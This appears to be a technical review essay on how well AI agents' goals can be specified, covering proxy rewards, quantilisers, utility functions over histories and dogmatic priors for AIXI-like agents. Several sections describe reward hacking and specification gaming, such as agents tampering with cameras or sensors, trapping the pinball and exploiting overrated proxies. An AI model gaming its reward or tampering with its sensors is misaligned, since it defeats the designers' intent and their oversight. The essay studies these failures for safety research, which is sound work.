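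For D to reach one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, so safe outcomes would have to be extremely rare. The length of an outcome alone does not show that they are. If half of all terabyte-long outcomes were safe, one bit would be enough to identify a safe one.

Such extreme rarity is somewhat plausible, because almost every possible terabyte of camera data is meaningless noise, and only a tiny fraction shows a future anything like ordinary life. But a designer could exclude most of the noise with one short rule, and the first theorem does not account for such rules.

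### When similar outcomes have similar value

The first theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that people like a garden with a healthy plant would then reveal nothing about how much they like the same garden with one leaf moved. A designer could not say "keep the plant alive", because no such general statement would be true of the reward function. Real goals are often easy to communicate because similar outcomes tend to have similar value.

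Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem relaxes the assumption. They sort outcomes into groups in which every outcome has the same reward, but knowing one group's reward still doesn't help predict another's. The formula is the same, except that *p* is now the highest probability with which a capable agent could reach a particular group.

Grouping outcomes can change both factors. The baseline then depends on how many groups are safe, and one group might contain all the noise. A group may also be much easier to reach than any single outcome in it, since the agent needs to reach only one of them.

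Marklund and colleagues argue that the second effect may be small. They consider a world without chance, in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Grouping then leaves *p* unchanged, so a contingency plan that needed a million outcomes would need a million groups.

Suppose instead that each group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, so the factor 1/*p* falls from a million to about 1.6. With the same threshold and baseline as before, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4 bits.

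Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes. A drought that kills every plant in the region eliminates all the futures with a living plant together, but if one watering can breaks, the robot can use another. The case for a prohibitive minimum therefore depends on how real outcomes resemble one another, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of this to future work.

### A proxy that is almost always right

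In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) make a more generous assumption, that researchers can train an agent whose values are guaranteed to agree with people's in nearly every state of the world. They ask whether any proxy that passes this test could still be catastrophic. They call a proxy catastrophic if expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit, however the agent optimises.

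The first version of the model has a finite number of states, each with a value from 0 to 1. If people give no state a perfect score of 1, a proxy with a single error can rank the worst state highest, by scoring that state at 1 and agreeing with people about all the others. Training can exclude such a proxy only by allowing no errors.

Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. The agent can send each train straight on or make it turn, and the trains crash if both turn.

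| State | Human value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three states out of four. It could be right far more often in a larger network, because each additional switch doubles the number of states. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, and one error among them could be enough to cause harm. If the researchers checked 10,000 states at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding that error.

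A second theorem covers worlds where people score states at three or more different levels and consider some states perfect. A catastrophic proxy must score every perfect state wrongly, along with at least one other state. If 50 of 1,000 states are perfect, it must score at least 51 wrongly.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the definition of catastrophe is strict. Suppose people gave a score of 1 to the outcome where both trains go straight, and the proxy agreed but also gave 1 to the crash. An agent maximising the proxy might choose either outcome, so few people would want to use it. The proxy still would not count as catastrophic, because some agents maximising it would avoid the crash.

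Cross and colleagues then consider a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Human value and proxy value both vary smoothly from 0 to 1. However small the tolerance, and however strict the limit on how often the two may differ by more than that tolerance, some proxy meets the limit and is still catastrophic. One can construct it by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point, along with a few smaller changes. A random test will hardly ever land on the spike, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will end up there.

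These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't give the probability that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the proxy in their proof as not particularly natural. They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values.

Estimating the danger requires knowing which proxies training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simpler proxies are more likely, since there is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. Under that assumption, a spike at exactly the worst point might be very unlikely. But simplicity depends on the language used to measure it, as it does for AIXI, so the assumption alone does not determine the probability.

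A harmful proxy can also be a simple rule rather than a spike. In Cohen's thought experiment, the rule "reward equals the number the camera reads" agrees with the intended goal until the agent interferes with the camera. Spikes are unnatural, which is reassuring about accidental errors scattered over a large space, but much less so about simple goals that match the right one during training.

A limit on the proxy's largest error would protect people, because a perfect maximiser loses little if its utility function is nearly right everywhere, as Tětek and colleagues showed. The proxies in these theorems qualify because the researchers limit only how often large errors occur.

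### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

Neth also observed that a proxy might include every attribute that matters but get the weights wrong, instead of leaving some attributes out. Cross and colleagues took up this suggestion and proved a theorem about proxies that increase with every attribute people care about.

Their theorem concerns efficient states, in which the agent cannot increase one attribute without reducing another. When the range of possible states is bounded, every efficient state maximises some proxy of this kind. The worst possible outcome is therefore the efficient state that people like least.

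In one restaurant example, an agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A proxy that increases with both can still lead it to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

The same can happen in the example of recommended content. If a proxy includes all four attributes but weights revenue 100 times as heavily as each of the others, true utility ends at about 10.3, compared with 14.1 for the proxy that left out diversity and well-being. Including everything people value in a proxy therefore doesn't guarantee a better result.

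But the theorem also implies a limit on the damage, because the agent will at least aim for an efficient state and so will not destroy things for no gain. How reassuring this is depends on how bad the worst efficient state is.

### Stopping short of the maximum

An agent that optimises only to a limited extent may be able to use a poor proxy safely. Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about this, which they call Goldilocks' law. Their limited agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from it. The optimisation pressure is a number that sets how much weight the agent gives to proxy reward relative to the penalty.

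They prove that even if the designer can supply very little information, some proxy optimised at some level of pressure will do better than uninformed behaviour. The only condition is that the uninformed policies must sometimes differ in true reward. The theorem does not establish how large the improvement would be, or how a designer could find the right level of pressure without measuring true reward.

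*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the effect of pursuing a faulty proxy more strongly depends on where the proxy's errors lie. Its example has an agent with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. The first proxy overrates outputs that are initially rare. As pressure increases, true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to about 0.40, so stopping early would help. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start.

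Developers already limit optimisation when they train language models, either by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour or by stopping training early. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that found the same pattern of improvement followed by decline in training against a learned reward model, though the study used a second model in place of human judgement.

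Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the "quantiliser", an agent designed to stop short of maximising expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction. A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the top 10%.

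The railway junction illustrates the advantage. Suppose a human signaller sends both trains straight in 50% of cases, turns only train 2 in 30%, turns only train 1 in 19.9% and causes a crash in 0.1%. The agent's faulty proxy ranks the crash highest.

| Who chooses | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| Human signaller | 0.1% | 0.74 |
| 0.5-quantiliser | 0.2% | 0.90 |
| 0.1-quantiliser | 1% | 0.89 |
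| 0.01-quantiliser | 10% | 0.81 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0 |

The 0.1-quantiliser is ten times as likely as the signaller to cause a crash. This is the largest increase possible, because the method can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Expected hidden harm therefore rises at most tenfold. According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, the reason to prefer this design is that no other strategy offers a better guarantee if all we know about the hidden harm is that the base policy keeps it within some limit on average.

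*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out the conditions on this guarantee. It divides true utility into the part the proxy captures and a hidden part it misses. Quantilising offers the best guarantee when the hidden part can be extremely bad but not extremely good. If hidden losses are limited and hidden gains are not, either maximising the proxy or imitating people offers a better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only imitation offers any guarantee.

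Hidden gains matter because the base distribution might look safe only on average. Perhaps people occasionally do something with enormous benefits that the proxy doesn't measure. A quantiliser might stop doing it but keep doing the harmful things those benefits had offset.

Carey tested the method in three simulated tasks. A car had to climb a hill but received proxy reward for moving right, a hopping robot received proxy reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball instead of playing normally. Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilisers got better results. Imitating people worked slightly better than quantilising for the car and the pinball player. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, and only when it chose from the top 1% of demonstrations.

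Repeated decisions are harder, as Taylor recognised. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual actions in a row, and a 0.1-quantiliser chooses each action separately. If each action becomes ten times as likely, the whole sequence becomes 100,000 times as likely.

The base distribution also has to be good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) warns that choosing at random among high-scoring policies may achieve nothing if most of them lead to the same faulty reward. For example, if one policy earns a high score honestly and a thousand earn it by tampering with the sensor, an agent that chooses among them at random will usually tamper.

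*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a modest benefit from a similar method in an experiment with robots. A robot generated 75 candidate actions, and a separate program scored them. Always taking the highest score favoured actions that the program had overrated. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores, worked best when the preference for high scores was moderate. The better settings raised the rate of safe completion by 8 or 9 percentage points from 43.8%, but no single setting was best for every kind of scoring error.

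In *When to use quantilization*, a less technical account, Carey doubts that the method can make a fully general, autonomous agent safe, because such an agent's actions could have vast effects, good or bad. He considers it an open question whether any important task meets Taylor's conditions. One condition is that the task requires only somewhat better than human performance, which excludes finding a cure that no person could have found.

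### Changing the proxy along the way

Designers might also avoid the problem by changing the goal over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest regularly giving the agent a new proxy based on the attributes that matter most at the time. In the content example, designers might start with diversity if the system showed everyone the same few videos, then switch to well-being once that became the greater concern.

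They prove that this produces steady improvement if the agent wastes nothing and does not change the world too quickly for people to respond. If the agent can also hold every attribute outside the current proxy constant, people can guide it to the best possible state by always choosing the attributes that matter most and least, so that the agent trades one for the other.

Neth objects that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything they care about. This method requires people to know how much each attribute matters in each state, and it requires the agent to hold constant things that perhaps nobody can measure. If all that were possible, people might not need a proxy.

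His own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less of people. They let the agent pursue the best proxy they have, stop it when things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even that may be difficult if the damage is delayed or has several possible causes. The agent must also allow people to switch it off.

Marklund and colleagues also favour continued learning. Their theorems concern a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about the world. An agent that could ask questions, receive feedback and learn from what it observed would need less information at the start.

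A value learner does this, although Dewey's formula gives it a fixed utility function over histories. The first two theorems do not apply to it, because they assume that what is attainable reveals nothing about what people want. That assumption fails when people are part of the world the agent acts in. For example, an honest gardener asks for a living plant only if they want one, so the robot can reach a history containing that request only if the gardener wants a living plant. The designers can therefore leave much of the goal for the robot to discover, but they still have to supply the rule for interpreting the gardener's answers. If that rule is wrong, it is a proxy too, and the robot may look for the answers that the rule overrates most.

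## Whether every human goal can be written as a utility function

Dewey claimed that a suitable utility function exists for "any set of human goals". Some critics think this claim is empty because a suitable utility function exists for every agent, even one that does nothing sensible. Others think it is false because some of what people want does not fit on a single numerical scale.

### A utility function for every agent

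An early draft of *Learning What to Value* contained a short proof that every agent is an observation-utility maximiser. Take any agent A whose actions depend in a fixed way on its history, and define U like this:

```
U(h) = 1   if every action in h is the one A would have taken at that point
U(h) = 0   otherwise
```

An agent that maximises this U behaves exactly as A does. For example, if A is a garden robot that spins on the spot and ignores the plants, U gives 1 to a history of uninterrupted spinning. Spinning gets the top score whatever the robot believes about the world, so the proof works for any belief distribution.

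The function has to be all-or-nothing. Suppose it instead gave one point for every step on which the robot acted like A, and the robot's battery lasted 100 steps, or 1,000 if the robot plugged itself in once. A would keep spinning until the battery ran out, but a maximiser would plug the robot in, giving up one point to gain another 900.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) applies the same idea to an agent that seems irrational. The agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. It ends up with an apple again and is three pence poorer. But if it likes bananas best at the first swap, carrots best at the second and apples best at the third, then each penny bought what it wanted, and we can describe it as maximising expected utility.

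Dewey left the proof out of the published paper. In online discussions of the draft, critics objected that this U plays no part in the agent's choice. To find out which action scores 1, we have to run A, and by then we already know what the agent will do. Defenders replied that a program could run A as a subroutine, score each available action and take the one with the highest score. Such a program is a utility maximiser by definition, even if the scoring is redundant.

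Both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. The proof shows that some utility function represents any given behaviour. Designers need to write a utility function that will produce behaviour they cannot yet describe, and the proof doesn't help them do that. Designers who want a robot to keep plants alive know the result they want but not the motor commands that produce it. To write down Dewey's U, they would already need a program that gardens well. If they had only a program that overwaters cacti, U would assign its highest value to overwatering cacti.

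Writing out the behaviour in full is also infeasible, because the number of possible histories grows too quickly. A utility function such as "score 1 if the plant is alive at the end" takes one line, but the designers must still connect "plant" and "alive" to the robot's observations.

### Does coherence make an agent goal-directed?

The proof also undermines a common argument about advanced AI. According to this argument, an agent whose preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will accept a money pump, as the fruit trader seemed to. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off for certain. The conclusion is that a very capable agent, which would avoid money pumps, will act as an expected utility maximiser and therefore be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines being goal-directed as consistently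 doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah rejected the last step. A robot that only twitches maximises some utility function over histories, and nobody can money-pump it, because it never trades. But it has no aim in any ordinary sense, and no reason to gather resources or protect itself. Most of the axioms concern gambles, so in a world without chance they require little more than a consistent ranking of whole histories. An agent lives through only one history, so its behaviour can never reveal an inconsistent ranking.

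Shah did not conclude that advanced AI would be harmless. He thought people would probably want to build goal-directed systems, and that an agent with a simple, explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed. Both claims are about designers and their methods, and the axioms do not imply either of them.

One reply is that utility functions favouring twitching or circular trades are not a worry, because developers grade AI systems by results, and this would weed out such functions. That may well be true, but it is an extra premise of the kind Shah asked for, since it restricts which utility functions an agent is likely to have.

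Grace argued that coherence still creates some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Bales accepts a weak version of this, in which the pressure makes an advanced AI more like an expected utility maximiser than it would otherwise be. He doubts that the pressure would make it a full expected utility maximiser, because avoiding every possible money pump takes a lot of effort and may bring little benefit. Company boards, for example, decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in highly competitive markets. A fraudster can also cheat an agent by lying to it, even if its preferences are perfectly consistent.

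Bales concludes that calling an agent an expected utility maximiser predicts nothing until we limit the utilities and probabilities it might have.

### Goals that leave nothing best to do

Even when its utility function U is fully specified, an agent may have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter guarantee one only for continuous utility functions, and in their counterexample it is always better to press a button one cycle later. Some human goals have the same problem. If a wine improves a little every year forever, but is worth nothing to its owner unless they open it, there is no best year to open it.

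If opening the wine in year *n* scores 1 − 1/*n*, waiting a century gets within 1% of the upper limit, and a person would settle for that. A strict maximiser cannot settle, so its designers must add something to the goal, such as a deadline or a discount on later years. Dewey's formula has a last cycle, which works as a deadline. With finitely many actions and observations, there is always a best policy, and the robot opens the wine just before the end.

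Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists, but a best policy can also exist without it. For example, a U that assigns 1 if the robot ever plants a tree and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because a history can go any number of cycles without a tree and still end up with either score. Planting a tree at once is still a best policy, since it guarantees a score of 1.

### When a history breaks off

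Human goals also rarely specify what an interrupted history is worth. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the cautious policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3 if nothing counts after the interaction ends. The risky policy earns 2 per cycle while it lasts, but on average it collects only a third of the total weight on future rewards. The other two thirds belong to cycles that never happen. If the designers credit each lost cycle with *c*, the risky policy is worth

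```
(1/3) × 2  +  (2/3) × c
```

| Credit for each lost cycle | Cautious policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as if the agent had died | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1, the lowest reward in the example | 1 | 4/3 |
| 2, as if nothing had happened | 1 | 2 |

The agent takes the risk whenever *c* is above 0.5. A goal such as "earn as much reward as possible" doesn't determine the value of *c*, so two designers could implement that goal in good faith and build agents that make opposite choices.

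The designers of an agent like AIXI cannot avoid the question by keeping the agent out of danger, because some of the programs among its hypotheses stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out in advance. Such a program can be interpreted as predicting the agent's death, or as having run out of predictions, so that the agent knows nothing about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the stopping of these programs tends to match a real chance of death. For the second interpretation, they examine a rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. In the example, that continuation still gives 1 per cycle, so the rule makes the agent reckless.

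Assigning zero to lost cycles can also affect which policy the agent prefers. Suppose the designers subtract 3 from every reward in the example. If histories never ended, this would not change which policy is better. But with zero for lost cycles, the cautious policy is now worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent prefers the policy that will probably end its existence soon. Researchers had already described suicidal behaviour in AIXI-like agents whose rewards are all negative.

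### What a sum of rewards leaves out

Much of the literature on whether goals can be expressed as numbers concerns reward rather than utility. It starts from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly when this is true. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over finite histories, and considers a reward that depends only on the latest step.

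Such a reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more. The extra axiom requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor can depend on the step but not on the histories, and it acts as the discount on later rewards.

Caring for a thirsty plant is a sensible goal that can break this rule. Watering it once scores 1, while watering it twice drowns it and scores 0, the same as never watering it. Watering once is therefore 1 better than not watering. If we add an extra watering to the start of both histories, we compare watering twice with watering once, and the difference is −1. The factor would have to be −1, which the axiom does not allow. A fixed reward for each watering cannot make the first watering good and the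 second bad.

The robot could manage if it observed the soil's moisture, because the reward could then depend on that reading. Otherwise, the reward can depend on the history. Bowling and colleagues point out that if we define each reward as the change in utility since the previous step, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The first watering then earns 1 and the second −1. This works for any utility function over finite histories, but whoever calculates the reward has to remember the whole history.

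*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also found tasks that no memoryless reward can express, and gave efficient algorithms that detect such tasks and construct a reward for the others. Suppose a robot passes two doors and must turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Whatever reward we attach to each turn, the totals for left–right and right–left have the same sum as the totals for left–left and right–right, so the two acceptable routes cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. A U over histories can express this task by assigning higher utility to histories in which the turns differ.

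*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) begins with a result much like Dewey's proof. If a task is defined as a single policy that chooses one fixed action in each state, there is always a memoryless reward that makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate consider this definition too weak because learning algorithms seldom find the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies an algorithm might produce. Dewey's all-or-nothing U does not do this, since it gives 0 both to a robot that makes one wrong turn and to one that burns down the house.

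With this stricter definition, Skalse and Abate find that memoryless rewards cannot express most tasks of three types. One type is caution about risk. Many people would take a certain reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. A designer could express this preference by scoring each history by the square root of its total reward, which makes the certain option worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no other memoryless reward can produce such a curved score across all possible histories, at least when each step counts for half or more of the step before. Dewey's U can apply the square root directly because it has access to the total.

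Another type of goal concerns what is possible rather than what happens, as in the instruction "always be able to return to where you started". An ordinary reward can express this in any one environment that the designer knows well, but no single reward expresses it in every environment. A utility function U over histories can do so by including beliefs, as in Hibbard's recipe. If the robot goes through a door and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it locked behind it, U can score the history at 0.7. The average of these scores over all the histories the robot expects equals the true chance of being able to return, provided that the beliefs in U are accurate.

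### Several objectives at once

The remaining type, tasks with several objectives, is harder for utility functions too. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can rank policies correctly for such a task only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the expected rewards for each objective. This rules out giving one objective absolute priority, judging a policy by whichever objective it serves worst, or maximising one objective subject to a minimum level of another. A utility function over histories generally cannot express these rules either, because they apply to averages over many possible histories.

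Bowling and colleagues use the example of an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and they show that goals with a constraint can violate the axioms of independence and continuity. Suppose the taxi must be as quick as possible while keeping the chance of a crash to 1% or less. Driving fast scores 10 for speed with a 2% chance of a crash, and driving slowly scores 5 with no chance of one, so the taxi should drive slowly.

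Now suppose there is an even chance that the passenger will cancel, in which case the taxi stays parked. The overall chance of a crash under the fast plan falls to 1%, so the rule now favours driving fast. Yet a possible cancellation is no reason to drive differently if the passenger does turn up. A utility function avoids this problem by subtracting a fixed loss for each crash. If the loss is above 250, slow driving has the higher expected utility whether or not the passenger might cancel. The rule looks like a rough substitute for a trade-off nobody wanted to state, and the utility function seems to describe what people want better than the rule does.

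Other cases favour the critics. A robot has enough water to save only one of two neighbours' plants, and many people would want it to toss a coin. If U scores only which plant survives, the toss is worth the average of the two outcomes, so it can never be worth more than both. But a U over histories can include a small bonus for the toss, since the history records it.

This defence can be made for any preference, and it was also made for the fruit trader. It is convincing in the coin case because people do care about fair treatment and would say so if asked. The only evidence for the fruit trader's changing tastes was that they fitted the trades.

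### When people's goals conflict

A "set of human goals" may belong to more than one person. Bales describes a board on which Alice and Bob prefer option X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the preferences of a group and each of its members have utility functions, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not fix the weights, so a designer can write a U for Alice, Bob and Carol only after deciding how much each of them counts.

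Individual moral convictions can clash in the same way. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues from such clashes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function in the strict sense. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, and concerns how good it is for different populations to exist. The welfare levels here are illustrative:

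1. Everyone in the first population has a welfare of 100.
2. Raise them all to 101, and add a huge number of people at 1, whose lives are just worth living. Benefiting everyone and adding worthwhile lives should not make things worse.
3. Share welfare equally, so that everyone has 2. If the added group is large enough, this should be at least as good as the great inequality before it.
4. Raise everyone to 3. This is better for every person, so it must be better.

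Most people also believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is one like this, it is at least as good as the fourth. But the previous steps imply that the fourth is better than the first, so no set of numbers can satisfy all four convictions.

Eckersley argues that learning the goal from people does not help, because their answers will contain the same circular ranking. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build a system that abandons one of the convictions while people agree so little about which one to give up. He prefers systems that are explicitly uncertain, which either treat some outcomes as incomparable or assign probabilities to different rankings.

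He proves that such uncertainty has a minimum size. If a system treats some outcomes as incomparable, it must do so for at least two of the comparisons in the circle. If it instead spreads its probability over complete rankings, each ranking violates at least one of the four convictions, so the probabilities of violating each conviction add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25% or more.

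Suppose a system assigns a 25% probability to each of four rankings, each of which violates a different conviction. It is then 75% confident in every step of the circle. If it acted on the more likely answer to each comparison, someone could keep it switching between the populations in a circle forever. To avoid this, Eckersley suggests that the system act only if one option is clearly the most likely to be best overall, and otherwise ask a person. Here each population has a 25% chance of being the best, so the system would ask a person.

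Dewey's value learner is uncertain about its goal, but this uncertainty would not satisfy Eckersley, because the learner still ranks all histories by giving each a single number. No matter how it divides probability among possible goals, the resulting ranking violates at least one conviction outright.

One defence of utility functions is that the theorem applies to every consistent and complete ranking, including one that a wise committee might draw up by hand. The four convictions contradict one another, so nothing could fulfil a goal that included them all. Eckersley accepts that his own systems will sometimes violate a conviction, if only by doing nothing. Dewey's claim about "any" goal has to exclude contradictory ones, which leaves the question of who should resolve a contradiction and when. Eckersley's proposal has the merit of leaving that decision to people for longer.

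### Preferences with gaps

People may also lack a preference where U requires one. Someone might be unable to rank becoming a musician against becoming a doctor, and still be unable to after learning that the doctor's job pays £100 more. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made them prefer the doctor's job.

Gaps in a person's preferences seem to expose them to a money pump. If the person can swap the doctor's job with the extra £100 for the musician's job, and later swap that for the doctor's job without the £100, they may end up £100 poorer without acting against any preference. A person with a memory can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option they have already given up. Philosophers disagree about whether this defence of incomplete preferences succeeds. Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict how an advanced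 AI will behave, but notes that others reject it.

When a person's preferences are incomplete but otherwise well behaved, a designer can usually fill the gaps, because many utility functions typically agree with every preference the person does have. An agent with any of these functions will never choose what the person firmly considers worse. But it will treat an arbitrary ranking as a real one. If U happens to put medicine slightly ahead, the agent gains by steering the person towards medical school.

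Designers could instead score a history by whether the person made the choice freely, which again is possible because U ranges over whole histories. Or they could leave the agent's own preferences incomplete, as some proposals for agents that accept being shut down do.

Psychologists have documented many ways in which people's choices break the axioms, which may seem a simpler objection to Dewey. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Eating cake does not show that a dieter wants to gain weight. This reply works for choices that people would call mistakes, but it is weaker for the coin toss and the two careers, where people often see nothing to correct.

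### What would settle the dispute

If someone has complete and consistent preferences between gambles over histories, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees a utility function, at least when there are finitely many histories. Whether people have such preferences, or would have them after careful thought, is partly an empirical question. Researchers could show people where their choices break an axiom, explain the consequences, and see which choices they change. If nearly everyone gave up circular trades and rules like the taxi's, but still tossed coins and declined to rank careers, designers would know that U must score how people reach decisions as well as the results.

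It would also help to know how much people lose when designers force a goal into a form that doesn't quite fit it. Skalse and Abate leave open whether anyone can put a limit on the worst loss from replacing several objectives with a single reward. If the limit is small, objections based on plural values would matter fairly little in practice, while a proof that the loss can be very large would strengthen Eckersley's case against utility functions in high-stakes systems.

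The claim that an agent is maximising a utility function is empty unless it can be used to predict what the agent will do. Someone who makes the claim can write down a short utility function over outcomes in advance, then check it against the agent's choices in new situations. Dewey's all-or-nothing function could never fail this test, because nobody can write it down without first finding out what the agent does.

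## How good the agent's beliefs must be

An agent with the right utility function can still do the wrong thing, because it calculates expected utility from its own probabilities, which may be wrong. The garden robot that overestimated the plant's chance of surviving without water had the same U as the robot that watered it.

### Where beliefs enter

Dewey's design with a fixed U uses beliefs in two places. P gives the probability of each history that an action might lead to. U then scores those histories, and if U is about plants or fires, it must turn each history into probabilities of what really happened.

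Consider again the robot that gives its plant a 0.7 chance of being alive and scores a history by that probability. It has test strips that turn green in a living plant's soil and brown in a dead plant's. If P and U both treat the strips as 90% reliable, using one gains the robot nothing in itself, just as looking through the camera gained it nothing.

Suppose the robot discovers that its strips turn green whatever they touch. P changes to reflect this, so the robot is certain that the next strip will turn green. But the designers wrote the figure of 90% into U, so U still scores a green strip at about 0.95. If the robot has time for only one job, it will dip a strip rather than plant a cutting that has a 90% chance of surviving. The careless sensor model in the fire example fails in the same way.

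The opposite disagreement also causes trouble. If U treats the strips as always green while P still treats them as 90% accurate, the robot expects a brown strip with probability 0.34. U's model gives that history zero probability, so Bayes' rule can't be applied and the designers must pick a score for it. If they pick 1, testing is worth about 0.80 and the robot tests in the hope of a brown strip. If they pick 0, testing is worth about 0.46 and the robot avoids the strips.

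Designers can avoid both problems by using the same probabilities in P and U, but the shared beliefs can still be false. If P and U both rest on the belief that weedkiller is plant food, a robot will pour it on the plant.

### The dogmatic prior

In pure prediction, experience largely corrects bad beliefs. AIXI's starting weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, but a program of fixed length can translate any such language into another, so changing the language changes the bound on prediction errors only by a constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves a similar result for trained predictors that approximate the ideal one. The constant may be large, however, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the error bounds, though finite, can be arbitrarily large for a particular sequence.

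Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that agents that act have no such protection. A prior is the set of weights an agent starts with, and they build a "dogmatic" one like this:

1. Start with AIXI's usual mixture of computable environments, with rewards between 0 and 1.
2. Pick any policy that a program can carry out, such as "always wait".
3. Define a trap world. As long as the agent waits, this world produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the usual mixture gives them. Once the agent does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 for ever.
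4. Give the trap world a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the result still counts as a universal prior.

With ε = 0.01, the agent gives the trap world a probability of about 0.99 and the usual mixture about 0.01. Suppose the usual mixture predicts an average reward of 0.1 for waiting and a perfect reward of 1 for watering:

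```
wait:    0.99 × 0.1  +  0.01 × 0.1  =  0.10
water:   0.99 × 0    +  0.01 × 1    =  0.01
```

The agent waits, and its probabilities do not change, because the trap world and the usual mixture assign the same probabilities to everything that happens to an agent that waits. After a million cycles it still gives the trap world a probability of 99%. Watering once would show whether it is in the trap world, but the agent will not try it unless the expected reward from waiting falls to about 0.01.

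*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) pairs every environment with a copy that has much more weight. The copy behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy, then punishes the agent forever. The construction therefore does not need a single bizarre world with half the weight.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference" prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime. It uses a language in which every program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaged over all the scramblings, every action has the same expected value, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

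A correct U does not protect Dewey's agent from the trap. If the agent disobeys, the trap world can produce whatever observations U scores lowest, such as endless images of a dead garden. If those observations bring the score close to the minimum, the agent will keep waiting, by the same calculation as before.

One defence is that nobody would choose such a prior, but it is hard to say what makes the language behind a prior natural. Genewein and colleagues describe the universal prior as mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary, and Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind their bad priors are unnatural. We could require short translations to and from some reference language, but someone would have to choose that language, and the dogmatic language can pass the test anyway. With ε = 0.01, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. Translating the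 other way takes a description of the policy, which is short for a policy like "always wait".

These priors show that ideal reasoning from experience cannot be relied on to correct a bad prior. We can't infer from their existence how often a sensible designer would choose one by accident.

### What remains of the guarantees

Leike and Hutter went through the senses in which researchers had called AIXI optimal:

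| Guarantee | Status |
|---|---|
| No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | True of AIXI, but also of every other policy |
| No agent has a higher average reward over all computable environments | True only under AIXI's own weights |
| The agent learns to predict the results of its own policy | True for any universal prior |
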